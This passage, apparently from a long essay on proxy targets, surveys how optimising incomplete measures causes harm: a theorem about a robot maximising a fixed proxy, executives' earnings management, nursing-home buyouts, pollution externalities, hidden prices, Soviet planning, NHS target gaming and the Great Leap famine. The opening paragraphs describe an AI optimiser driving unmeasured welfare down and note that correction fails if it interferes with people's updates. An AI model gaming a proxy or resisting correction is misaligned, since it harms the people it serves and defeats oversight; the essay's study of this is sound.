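The technician has her own preferences about how to spend her week. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot that has none and only maximizes the proxy its designer gives it. People value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The robot can rearrange the world freely within limited resources, so it can't increase every attribute at once.

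Their example is a site that recommends content and has to balance advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.4 each of the other two, for a total of 18.8. As the software shifts resources towards the proxy, the total climbs to 20, with 5 units of each, so anyone who checked during this stage would conclude that the proxy was a good one. But the software keeps shifting resources, and if no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

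Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The proxy must stay fixed and omit at least one attribute people value, and the robot must push the proxy as high as it can go. Large enough changes in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, which happens, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push people's welfare down to any level you name, however low. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes.

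Several of these conditions don't hold for real companies. Firms as Cyert and March describe them settle for good enough, so they don't push any number to its limit. Minimum wages and safety standards stop some omitted attributes from falling very far, which resembles the paper's remedy of holding those attributes constant. Boards revise pay contracts, which resembles its other remedy, to keep updating the proxy. In the paper, updating works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere with their corrections.

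*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a related result that fits profit well, since profit is supposed to be a means. In its example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, and then spends a long time in a state that gives little reward. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent gets the most proxy reward on average by staying there forever. A company that keeps accumulating money and never spends it on better pumps would be making the same mistake.

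### What executives do near a target

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 American finance executives and interviews with others. The survey asked what a company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80 per cent agreed that it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent agreed that it would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8 per cent said it would change its accounting assumptions. The study took place soon after the Enron scandal, and one executive remarked that auditors can question a company's accounts but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision.

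Another question described a company whose capital cost 12 per cent and which could take a project returning 16 per cent. On average, respondents put the chance of taking the project at 80 per cent if the company could still meet analysts' forecast of $1.90 a share, 59 per cent if taking it meant reporting $1.80, and 52 per cent if the company was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway.

In the most quoted finding, 78 per cent of respondents said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother (52 per cent would make a small sacrifice, 24 per cent a moderate one and 2 per cent a large one). The cases were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the people approached replied. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the executives may be choosing sensibly, because investors punish a missed target so severely that protecting long-term value could cost the company more than it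 saves.

Edmans and colleagues compared companies' behaviour with the dates on which their chief executives' shares vested, meaning that the executives became free to sell them. Boards mostly set these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to reflect a company's current prospects. The study used pay data from 2006 to 2010 and found, across 26,724 company-quarters, that investment grew more slowly when more shares vested. A typical increase in vesting shares (one standard deviation) went with a fall in investment growth worth about $1.8 million a year at the median company, or 11 per cent of the average investment rate. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more shares vested, and chief executives tended to sell just after it came out.

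These cuts may have removed waste. If executives generally invest too much, perhaps because they enjoy running bigger companies, attention to the share price could benefit the owners. Edmans and colleagues found no accompanying fall in operating costs or rise in sales growth, which counts against a general drive for efficiency, but they could measure only how much a company invested, not whether the investment was worthwhile. In 2018 the economist Steven Kaplan doubted more broadly that short-termism had done serious damage, because critics had been warning about it for decades and American corporate profits were high.

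In both of these studies, the likely victims are the shareholders. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta studied a case where the owners may have profited in ways that harmed patients: American nursing homes bought by private equity funds. These funds buy whole companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The nursing homes they bought tended to attract healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. The researchers instead compared nursing homes before and after purchase, and used how far patients lived from different facilities to separate the effect of the owner from the effect of who chose to go there.

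A 2021 working paper on nursing homes found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 10 per cent, counting deaths during the stay or within 90 days after it. That implied roughly 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. Nurse staffing fell, and spending shifted towards interest, rent and fees to the new owners. The version published in 2024 put the increase at 11 per cent. The estimate strictly applies only to patients whose choice of home depends on distance, and private equity funds have stronger financial incentives than most owners.

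Private equity ownership has had the opposite effect on restaurants. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen found that restaurant chains in Florida committed fewer health violations after private equity buyouts. Inspectors count those violations, and diners who get sick can eat somewhere else. A frail patient leaving hospital can rarely judge a nursing home in advance or move out of a bad one, and Medicare pays for the stay whether the home is good or bad.

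## When prices and competition serve people, and when they do not

Private equity funds wanted profit from both restaurants and nursing homes. The restaurants became cleaner, but more of the nursing home patients died. The two kinds of business operated in very different markets. Economists have worked out in some detail when the pursuit of profit serves customers, and their account is the best reason to think markets are often well aligned with the people who use them.

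### What people can learn from a price

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, supposes that tin has become scarcer, because a source of supply has gone or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and firms that use tin economize on it, whatever the cause. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, so people who have never bought tin adjust as well. Hayek argues that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction although only a handful may know why.

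Hayek was arguing against central planning. A planning board would need to know which cannery could switch from tin to glass next week and which ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek thought such facts could not reach the board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. The people on the spot already know these facts, and they can learn from the price of tin how badly everyone else wants it.

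Hayek conceded that these adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well when they become rigid. Prices also reflect only what buyers and sellers have to pay for. If smoke from a smelter makes a village ill and the villagers can't charge for it, tin costs the same as it would if nobody lived there. Hayek accepted that prices fail to account for pollution, as Chicago Policy Review's *When Costs Outweigh Benefits* (2012) points out.

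### The welfare theorem

The other classic argument for markets is mathematical. The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved in its modern form in 1951, gives conditions under which a market outcome is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Jensen relied on this kind of result when he argued that firms should maximize their market value.

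The conditions are strict:

- Everything people care about has a price, so there are no externalities.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- Both sides know what they are trading.
- People choose what they actually prefer, and there is always some small extra thing they would like.
- Prices have settled where buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer.

To prove this, suppose a rearrangement would leave Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana couldn't have afforded her new basket of goods at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. So the new baskets together cost more than people had to spend in total. But firms were already making the most valuable output they could at those prices, so they can't produce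 the new baskets. If Ana breathes smoke from a factory, the argument fails at the first step, because her welfare depends on something that isn't in her basket.

Efficiency does not measure how fairly goods are distributed. For example, a pharmacy might have one course of a drug left. A rich man will pay $2,000 for it to shorten a mild illness, and a woman who will die without it has $200. The pharmacy sells it to him, and the outcome is efficient because giving the drug to her would leave him worse off. Market demand depends on what people are willing and able to pay, not on how much they need something. According to a second theorem, markets could, under further conditions, reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributed wealth without changing anyone's behaviour. This is hard to arrange because real taxes change behaviour.

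Hayek thought economists who worked out the conditions for an optimum had solved the wrong problem, because they assumed that one mind could have all the data. He would therefore not have based his argument for markets on the theorem. No real market meets all of the theorem's conditions, so it matters which ones fail and by how much.

### A cost outside the price

Externalities are the easiest market failure to quantify. Suppose competing firms sell cement to a town. The buyer of the last tonne is willing to pay P = 100 − Q dollars, where Q is the number of tonnes sold. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $30 of damage to people living near the firms' kilns.

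Competition pushes the price down to $20, so buyers take 80 tonnes. But each tonne costs $50 including the damage, and only the first 50 tonnes are worth at least $50 to their buyers. The 80th tonne is worth $20 to its buyer, so producing it loses $30. The loss on the 30 extra tonnes averages $15 per tonne, for a total of $450.

A tax of $30 a tonne, equal to the damage, corrects this. The price rises to $50, and buyers purchase only 50 tonnes. The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes in 1920.

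| | No tax | Tax of $30 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes sold | 80 | 50 |
| Price | $20 | $50 |
| Value to buyers beyond what they pay | $3,200 | $1,250 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $1,500 |
| Damage to neighbours | $2,400 | $1,500 |
| Total gain to the town | $800 | $1,250 |

The town gains $450, but buyers lose $1,950 unless they get some of the revenue back, so they have good reason to oppose the tax. The neighbours still suffer $1,500 of damage, which the revenue could cover if the government chose to pay them. The tax also has to be about right. A tax of $10 would leave a loss of $200, while a tax of $60 would cut sales to 20 tonnes and waste $450, the same as having no tax.

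### Measuring the damage

Governments therefore need an estimate of the damage. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated it for air pollution from every American industry. They used a model of how pollutants travel, react in the air and affect health, crops and buildings. They added one ton of a pollutant at one source, recalculated the damage across the country, and repeated this for 10,000 sources and six pollutants. Multiplying the damage per ton by actual emissions gave a total of $184 billion in damage for 2002, mostly from early deaths.

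They then compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is the value of its output minus the inputs it buys from other firms. Damage clearly exceeded value added in seven industries. The ratio of damage to value added was 6.7 for waste incineration, 5.1 for oil-fired power stations, 4.7 for sewage treatment, 2.2 for coal-fired power stations, and between 1.4 and 1.9 for stone quarrying, marinas and a group of petroleum and coal products. Coal power mattered most because of its size. It did $53 billion of damage, more than a quarter of the national total, without counting carbon dioxide.

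The country would not necessarily be better off without these industries. If coal plants had to pay for the damage, they would cut their emissions and raise their prices, and the ratio would change. Sewage fees probably understate what people gain from clean streets and rivers. Coal plants already needed permits to emit sulphur dioxide, but for most of them the permit cost less than the damage. Muller and colleagues put the benefit of an efficient limit on these emissions at about $30 billion a year. The results also depend on assumptions about how deadly fine particles are and how to value a lost life, and the ratio for coal ranged from 0.8 to 5.6.

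Air pollution in the United States has since become less costly. Stanford University's *How much does air pollution cost us* puts the damage at about 5 per cent of national output in 2014, after it fell 20 per cent in six years. According to *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy*, damage fell from about 30 per cent of output after the Second World War to under 10 per cent in 2016. Output grew faster than output minus pollution damage before the Clean Air Act of 1970, and more slowly afterwards. That timing suggests that legislation caused much of the decline in damage.

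Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applied a later version of the method to the electricity that data centres use. He estimated the damage at about $25 billion in 2025, or 5 per cent of what the data-processing industry contributed to national output. In Wyoming the damage was more than twice the industry's output, and in North Dakota more than five times. Greenhouse gases account for about four-fifths of the national damage, so the estimate falls to $10 billion if a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage instead of $190. The pollution comes from power stations, so part of the damage Muller assigns to data centres is damage the older study assigned to electricity companies.

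People still dispute whether such estimates are good enough to use. Cato Institute's *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* argues that the link between fine particles and mortality is uncertain. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it has more confidence in the modelling. Uncertainty is a reason to use a range, because officials who compare costs and benefits in dollars can easily end up counting a benefit with no dollar value as zero, which is one of the least plausible estimates.

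### Who decides what people want?

The welfare theorem takes people's preferences as given. In the 1930s the economist William Hutt used the term "consumer sovereignty" for the idea that buyers determine what firms produce by choosing what to buy and what not to buy. Hutt judged economies by this standard, so he could criticize a monopolist for violating it by restricting supply.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in rich countries creates many of the wants it satisfies, directly through advertising and indirectly because people want what their neighbours have. He called this the dependence effect. If a company creates the desire for a gadget it makes, sales of the gadget are poor evidence that people needed it. Galbraith compared praising such production to applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself. He thought the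 result was too many private goods and too few public ones, such as schools and parks.

Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion did not follow. Very few wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate. People learn to want music and literature because somebody has produced them, and nobody concludes that these are worthless. He added that producers together influence what people want, but no single producer can determine it, because each buyer chooses among rival offers.

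Hayek was right that a want can be learned and still matter, but not every way of teaching it is acceptable. A reader who comes to love novels is usually glad of it, even when she knows how it happened. A user might not be glad that the click-through software Russell describes made her views more extreme because that made her easier to predict. Competition also protects buyers less when all the competitors push in the same direction, as tobacco companies did by advertising cigarettes.

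### Hidden prices

Firms can also profit without changing customers' tastes. The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, studied add-ons, the extras that people pay for after choosing the main product. Printer makers, for example, advertise cheap printers, but the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. In one survey the paper cites, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

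Gabaix and Laibson explain why competition may not end this, though many economists expected it to because an honest rival could expose the hidden price and win the customers. Suppose a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but each later spends $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing to provide. Competition then forces Hilton to advertise the room at $80, because hotels that keep the extra $20 as profit lose guests to hotels that cut their room rates.

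A rival called Transparent now offers rooms at $100 with free extras, and advertises that Hilton's extras are expensive. Guests who see the advertisement learn to avoid those extras, by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi instead of parking. If this costs them $10 in inconvenience, a night in Hilton's $80 room costs them $90, which is still cheaper than Transparent. So Transparent has paid for an advertisement that helps Hilton's guests, hurts Hilton and brings in no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It arises even when advertising is free and every guest sees it.

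Hilton makes no excess profit in this example. Guests who don't notice the extras subsidize those who do, and the careful guests go to $10 worth of effort to avoid services that cost nothing to supply.

Gabaix and Laibson show that competition can leave hidden prices in place, but not that it always will. If half of Hilton's guests already avoided the extras, Hilton would collect an average of only $10 a guest from them and would have to charge $90 for the room. Counting the inconvenience of avoiding the extras, a careful guest would then pay $100 at either hotel. If even more guests were careful, Transparent would be the better deal for them. The curse is also weaker when extras are hard to avoid, because guests who know about them can't stay at Hilton and avoid paying for them. *Consumer myopia, competition and the incentives to unshroud add-on information* instead assumes that warnings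 have more effect when more firms give them, and finds that hiding becomes less common as the number of competitors rises.

### Products people wish did not exist

The hotel guests in this model make a mistake, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a case where buyers may understand the product and still end up worse off. They asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students chose between keeping the account and various sums of money, under rules that meant they could not gain by overstating their price.

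The average user wanted $55 to quit TikTok by herself, and $39 if the other participating students at her university were also asked to quit for money. When the researchers asked about deactivating all participating students' accounts, including her own, she was willing to pay $24 for it, and 60 per cent of users put a negative value on TikTok's existence. For Instagram the figures were $47, $37 and a payment of $6, with 46 per cent of users giving a negative value.

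These answers are consistent. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, she is at −$24 while everyone uses it. She would be at −$79 if she alone left, because she would have to be paid $55 to do that, so she stays. Students most often gave fear of missing out as the reason. When Bursztyn and colleagues included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to shut it down rose to $43, as they report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

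Researchers usually measure a product's value by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user. The measure misses an externality, because each person who joins makes life a little worse for those who don't. A company can therefore increase demand by making life worse for people who aren't its customers. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Apple may benefit in this way from the green bubbles that show iPhone users when they are texting someone who doesn't have an iPhone.

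The sample was narrow and partly self-selected. Only 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Of those who agreed, 57 per cent said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. The researchers said they would carry out a large deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram. We also don't know whether students would have enjoyed the month as much as they expected. But a general dislike of phones or technology companies can't explain the results, because the same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps.

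### How much of the gain firms keep

There is also a great deal of evidence that markets serve people, and some of the strongest concerns innovation. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes a study by William Nordhaus, one of the economists behind the pollution estimates. He estimated that from 1948 to 2001, American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the benefit from new technology as profit beyond a normal return on their investment and risk. They captured about 7 per cent of the benefit in the first year, and competition, imitation and expiring patents then reduced their extra profits by a fifth each year. Nearly all the rest of the benefit reached consumers through lower prices.

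Nordhaus derived this average from a model, and he expected large differences between industries. A drug company with a strong patent may keep much of the gain, while the inventors of better weather forecasting earn very little. The estimate also doesn't subtract harm to third parties. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the view that companies extract most of the value they create. It does suggest a different fault in profit as a proxy, since firms have too little reason to make inventions that mostly benefit other people.

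Chatbots may be a recent example. Avinash Collis, an economist who measures the value of digital goods, estimates that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid, while the companies took in about $7 billion in revenue. On those figures, users received 93 per cent of the gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a survey from March 2026, users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up these tools for a month, but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the benefit. Respondents valued only their own access, as in the standard measure of TikTok's value, so the survey could not detect a trap of the kind Bursztyn and colleagues found.

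### Has competition weakened?

Without competition, companies have less reason to pass gains on to customers. In 2020 Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger reported that the average American markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, had risen from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Many people took this as evidence that companies had become much freer to overcharge.

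Nobody can observe markups across a whole economy directly, so De Loecker and his colleagues estimated them from company accounts. They multiplied each firm's ratio of sales to production costs by a measure of how much output rises when the firm buys more inputs. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the calculation and found that the original code had dropped 27 per cent of the observations, which the article did not mention. With those observations restored, the average markup in 2016 is still close to the original estimate, but almost all of the rise comes from finance and insurance. Without that sector, the average markup rose only from just under 30 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 35 per cent.

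The figures for finance are doubtful. The accounts treat a bank's interest income as sales but usually don't count the interest it pays as a production cost. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016.

De Loecker and his colleagues replied that a few outliers in the pharmaceutical industry caused the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry from the data, and the results changed little. They do confirm part of the original study, that sales have shifted towards firms with high markups, but they found that markups fell within the average firm.

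Other evidence is also mixed. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), a review by the think tank ITIF, cites research finding that concentration is lower or falling when economists define markets narrowly, as sets of products that buyers would substitute for one another. Baker and Scott Morton maintain that market power has grown for decades, citing the agreement among studies with different methods and weaknesses. The claim that markups tripled across the economy now looks wrong. A smaller rise, concentrated in some industries, remains quite possible, and high markups can come from barriers to entry or from a better product.

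National averages are a poor guide to whether a particular market serves people. More competition can do harm. If a single company owned all the cement kilns, it would have to lower the price on every tonne to sell more. It would therefore sell 40 tonnes at $60, close to the ideal of 50 tonnes, and the loss would be $50 instead of $450 under competition. The economist James Buchanan noted in 1969 that a pollution tax can backfire for the same reason. A $30 tax on this monopolist would cut sales to 25 tonnes and raise the loss to about $312.

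### What competition needs in order to work

A bakery that sells stale bread soon has to improve or close. Its customers can taste the bread and they buy it every few days, so they find out quickly and lose little by trying another shop. They have money to spend and other bakeries within reach. The people who eat the bread either pay for it or live with someone who does, and nobody has to stay with a bad bakery just because their friends buy there. Under these conditions, customers are fairly safe even if the baker cares only about profit.

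When a market fails to serve people, the remedy depends on what is missing. If customers can't see the full price when they choose, requiring advertised prices to include unavoidable charges makes comparison easier, though it wouldn't help with Hilton's optional extras. If customers can't judge quality, inspectors can do it for them and publish the results. If there are too few independent sellers, governments can block mergers and punish price-fixing, including any that competitors might carry out through pricing software. People who can't afford bread need help from outside the market, as money or as bread. To escape the social media trap, many users have to decide together, because each of them would lose by acting alone.

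Adding competitors is no substitute for these measures. Most of the harm from leaded petrol fell on people other than the driver who bought it, so drivers had no reason to pay more for unleaded, and a new refiner would have faced the same pressure to add lead.

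## Official targets in state bureaucracies

Governments often step in where markets fail people, for instance by limiting pollution or paying for the care of patients who have no money. Most of the agencies that do this work have no shareholders and earn no profit, but they still use proxies to guide their decisions. One of the worst disasters to result from this happened in a country that had abolished almost all private business.

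### Files and numbers

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber described a bureaucracy as a hierarchy of officials with fixed duties who apply general rules to written files. Files allow an office to treat similar cases alike and to continue a case after the official handling it retires. Weber thought this made bureaucracy superior to older kinds of administration, much as machines are to handwork. But relying on files also means that a minister responsible for a million cases knows them only through what junior staff wrote down.

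The political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for making a society easy for officials to understand through records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes how governments imposed permanent surnames and standard weights and mapped who owned each field, because tax collectors otherwise had to rely on local people who had good reason to mislead them. Officials sometimes changed the world to match their records. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted a steady, countable supply of timber, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop did well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up. The second often did much worse, but this took most of a century to become apparent.

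Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it measures. It resembles Goodhart's law but puts more weight on the damage to the activity. Campbell's examples include American police departments whose superiors judged them by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Police could raise the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence if he confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. The burglar then got out sooner, and nobody kept looking for whoever had committed the burglaries he falsely confessed to.

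### The planning ratchet

Soviet planners told each state factory how much to produce. They couldn't inspect every workshop to see how much it could make, so they based each year's target partly on the previous year's output. Economists call this the ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

Suppose a factory can make 118 tonnes of nails a year, and this year's target is 100. The manager gets a bonus of 1,000 roubles for reaching the target and 10 roubles for each tonne above it. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, analyses this kind of two-part bonus. The planners set each new target 3 tonnes above the previous year's output, and they never lower one. If the manager makes all 118 tonnes, he earns 1,180 roubles, but his next target is 121 tonnes, which he can't reach, so he never gets another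 bonus. If he makes exactly 100 tonnes, he earns 1,000 roubles and next year's target is only 103. By only just meeting the target each year, he can collect a bonus for seven years, or 7,000 roubles in total. Over those years the factory makes 63 tonnes less than it could have.

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) formally models how a manager weighs a better reward now against harder targets later. His choice depends on how long he expects to stay, so a manager who knew he was moving to another factory in January would make all 118 tonnes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes the economist Alec Nove's advice that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan but never 125.

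In 1980 David Granick argued from statistics that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good performance. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replied with East German data showing that planners there did adjust targets partly in response to performance. It also argued that Granick's own Soviet sources showed the same thing.

Planners could avoid the ratchet by giving every factory the same target, whatever it had produced before. But the best factories could then let their output fall to that target without losing anything. Bevan and Hood point out that reducing either problem tends to make the other worse. Neither solution helps planners choose what to measure. Managers had reason to make big nails if their target was a weight, and small ones if it was a number.

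### Waiting times in the English health service

Tony Blair's government brought a much milder version of this system to the National Health Service in England. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, and later for ambulance and other trusts. The rating combined about fifty kinds of target, but a few, mostly about waiting times, mattered most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers with poor results risked public shame and dismissal.

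Reported waits in England fell fast. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in accident and emergency departments stayed longer than the four-hour target, compared with 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Before the star ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By early 2003, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings. In March 2003, 10 per cent of patients waiting for a planned hospital admission in Scotland had waited more than a year, as had 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, while England reported almost none.

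Some of the improvement was false. An inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of responses normally falls off gradually as the minutes pass, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of calls just after it. Another target gave hospitals twelve hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed, and some staff met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Auditors also found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

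In other cases the figures were accurate, but staff had shifted the delay to waits that nobody measured. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when an employer rewards only one of two tasks, although here the manager faced dismissal rather than the loss of a bonus.

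Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because no one had systematically audited the data. Patient surveys suggest that a good part of it was. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients said they had, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in LSE's account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the system worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. In 2010 the economist Carol Propper and her colleagues compared the UK countries and found that the targets had shortened waits without any apparent decline in other aspects of care. Both findings may be right, because an average can hide serious harm in one eye clinic.

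### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise China's farm and industrial output. The state had already merged private farms into collectives and banned private trade in grain. Each autumn it took a quota of grain from the collectives to feed the cities, build reserves and pay for imported machinery, and the collectives lived on the rest.

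In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, the Communist Party punished about half a million people, many of them officials, for criticizing its policies. Local officials had just watched this happen, and they now competed to please Mao. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how claimed wheat yields quadrupled between June and September 1958 as villages tried to outdo one another. All twenty-two provinces in its data over-reported that year's harvest, by between 13 per cent (Jilin) and 308 per cent (Shandong). According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), reported national output was 88 per cent too high in 1958 and 59 per cent too high in 1959.

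The government believed enough of this to act on it. It moved millions of farm workers into industry, cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth, and in 1959 exported more than four million tons of grain. The harvest fell by 15 per cent that year, yet the state took more grain than in 1958. Officials who had boasted of huge harvests now had to deliver the grain. Many accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

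Estimates of the death toll from China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole still had enough food to prevent these deaths. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,300 calories a day remained for each rural person, nearly three times what they calculate people needed to stay alive. They also found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person.

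Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the state fixed quotas in advance from past harvests, often two or more years old, and took proportionally more from productive regions. In their example, two farming regions each need 100 tons of grain. Region A usually harvests 250 tons and region B 170, and every year the state takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B. In a bad year both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136, which leaves 94 tons in A and 107 in B. Together the regions still have slightly more than they need, but people starve in A, even though it grew more food than B. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

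Fan and colleagues doubt that the quotas were so rigid. After floods in 1954 and 1956, the government took less grain from the affected provinces and sent some of them aid. Procurement failed to adjust to the harvest only in 1959 and 1960, which they attribute to the central government not knowing what was happening. To test this, they compared Beijing's decisions about how much grain to move out of each province with provincial officials' decisions about how much procured grain to sell back to villages. In 1959 the officials were already selling back more in the provinces where the famine was worse. Beijing did not favour those provinces in its transfers until 1961, by which time, they estimate, more than 15 million people had died.

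This is good evidence that provincial officials knew about the famine, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not. Leaders who knew about the deaths and cared more about industry might have made the same transfers. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the party's main supporters and that Mao reversed most of his policies in 1961. They also mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told these officials to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that everything was under control.

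The two explanations are compatible, because exaggerated reports of one harvest would raise the quotas for later ones. Meng and colleagues also point out that before the Great Leap, local leaders had often underreported grain, partly to keep expectations of future harvests low. This is another example of the ratchet, and quotas that did not depend on current reports were partly a defence against it. Once superiors began rewarding big harvests and punishing doubters, officials exaggerated their harvests instead.

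County records support this account. He and Wu found that officials exaggerated harvests more, and took too much grain more often, in counties where the 1957 purge had more victims. An increase from 55 victims to 226 was associated with a rise of about 8 per cent in the death rate. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties that received different yield targets because of their location. They found that a one standard deviation increase in the target raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand.

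### When targets work

English hospitals and Chinese communes both faced demanding targets and produced false figures. Of the many differences between the two countries, one that clearly mattered was who checked the figures. In England, auditors visited 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors in 19 of them, including deliberate misreporting at three. Patients also answered surveys that hospital managers did not run. In China, local governments controlled the local statistical offices. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the true figures in case anyone in Beijing asked. The ministries above Soviet factories also had little reason to expose false production figures, because they depended on the same figures themselves.

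Measuring several things at once also helps, as long as they include what people would otherwise neglect. A target for follow-up appointments might have protected the eye patients. Adding measures isn't enough by itself, since the star ratings used about fifty and had no relationship to the quality of hospitals' adult critical care. Bevan and Hood also suggest keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards and adding random visits, because staff often tell inspectors things that are missing from the figures.

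Staff will report bad results only if it is safe for them to do so. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the operations itself. In 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, criticized the Great Leap and the false harvest reports, and Mao purged him. Local officials learned that it was dangerous to question the reports. In England the threat of dismissal also discouraged honesty, though far less violently, since an honest manager could lose her job to one who adjusted the waiting list. Agencies that use software to meet a target, as some have in enforcing welfare rules, may lose the staff who would have noticed a mistake.

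### Failure without bankruptcy

A private company that made only giant nails would soon run short of customers, whatever its managers told head office, and would go bankrupt if it didn't change. A Soviet factory that met its target with giant nails had succeeded by the official measure, and its customers usually had no other supplier. Chinese villagers had even less recourse, and the government stopped them from moving away. Without a legal market, Beijing couldn't learn of a grain shortage from rising prices, as users of tin do in Hayek's example. China also had no free press or contested elections through which the shortage could become known.

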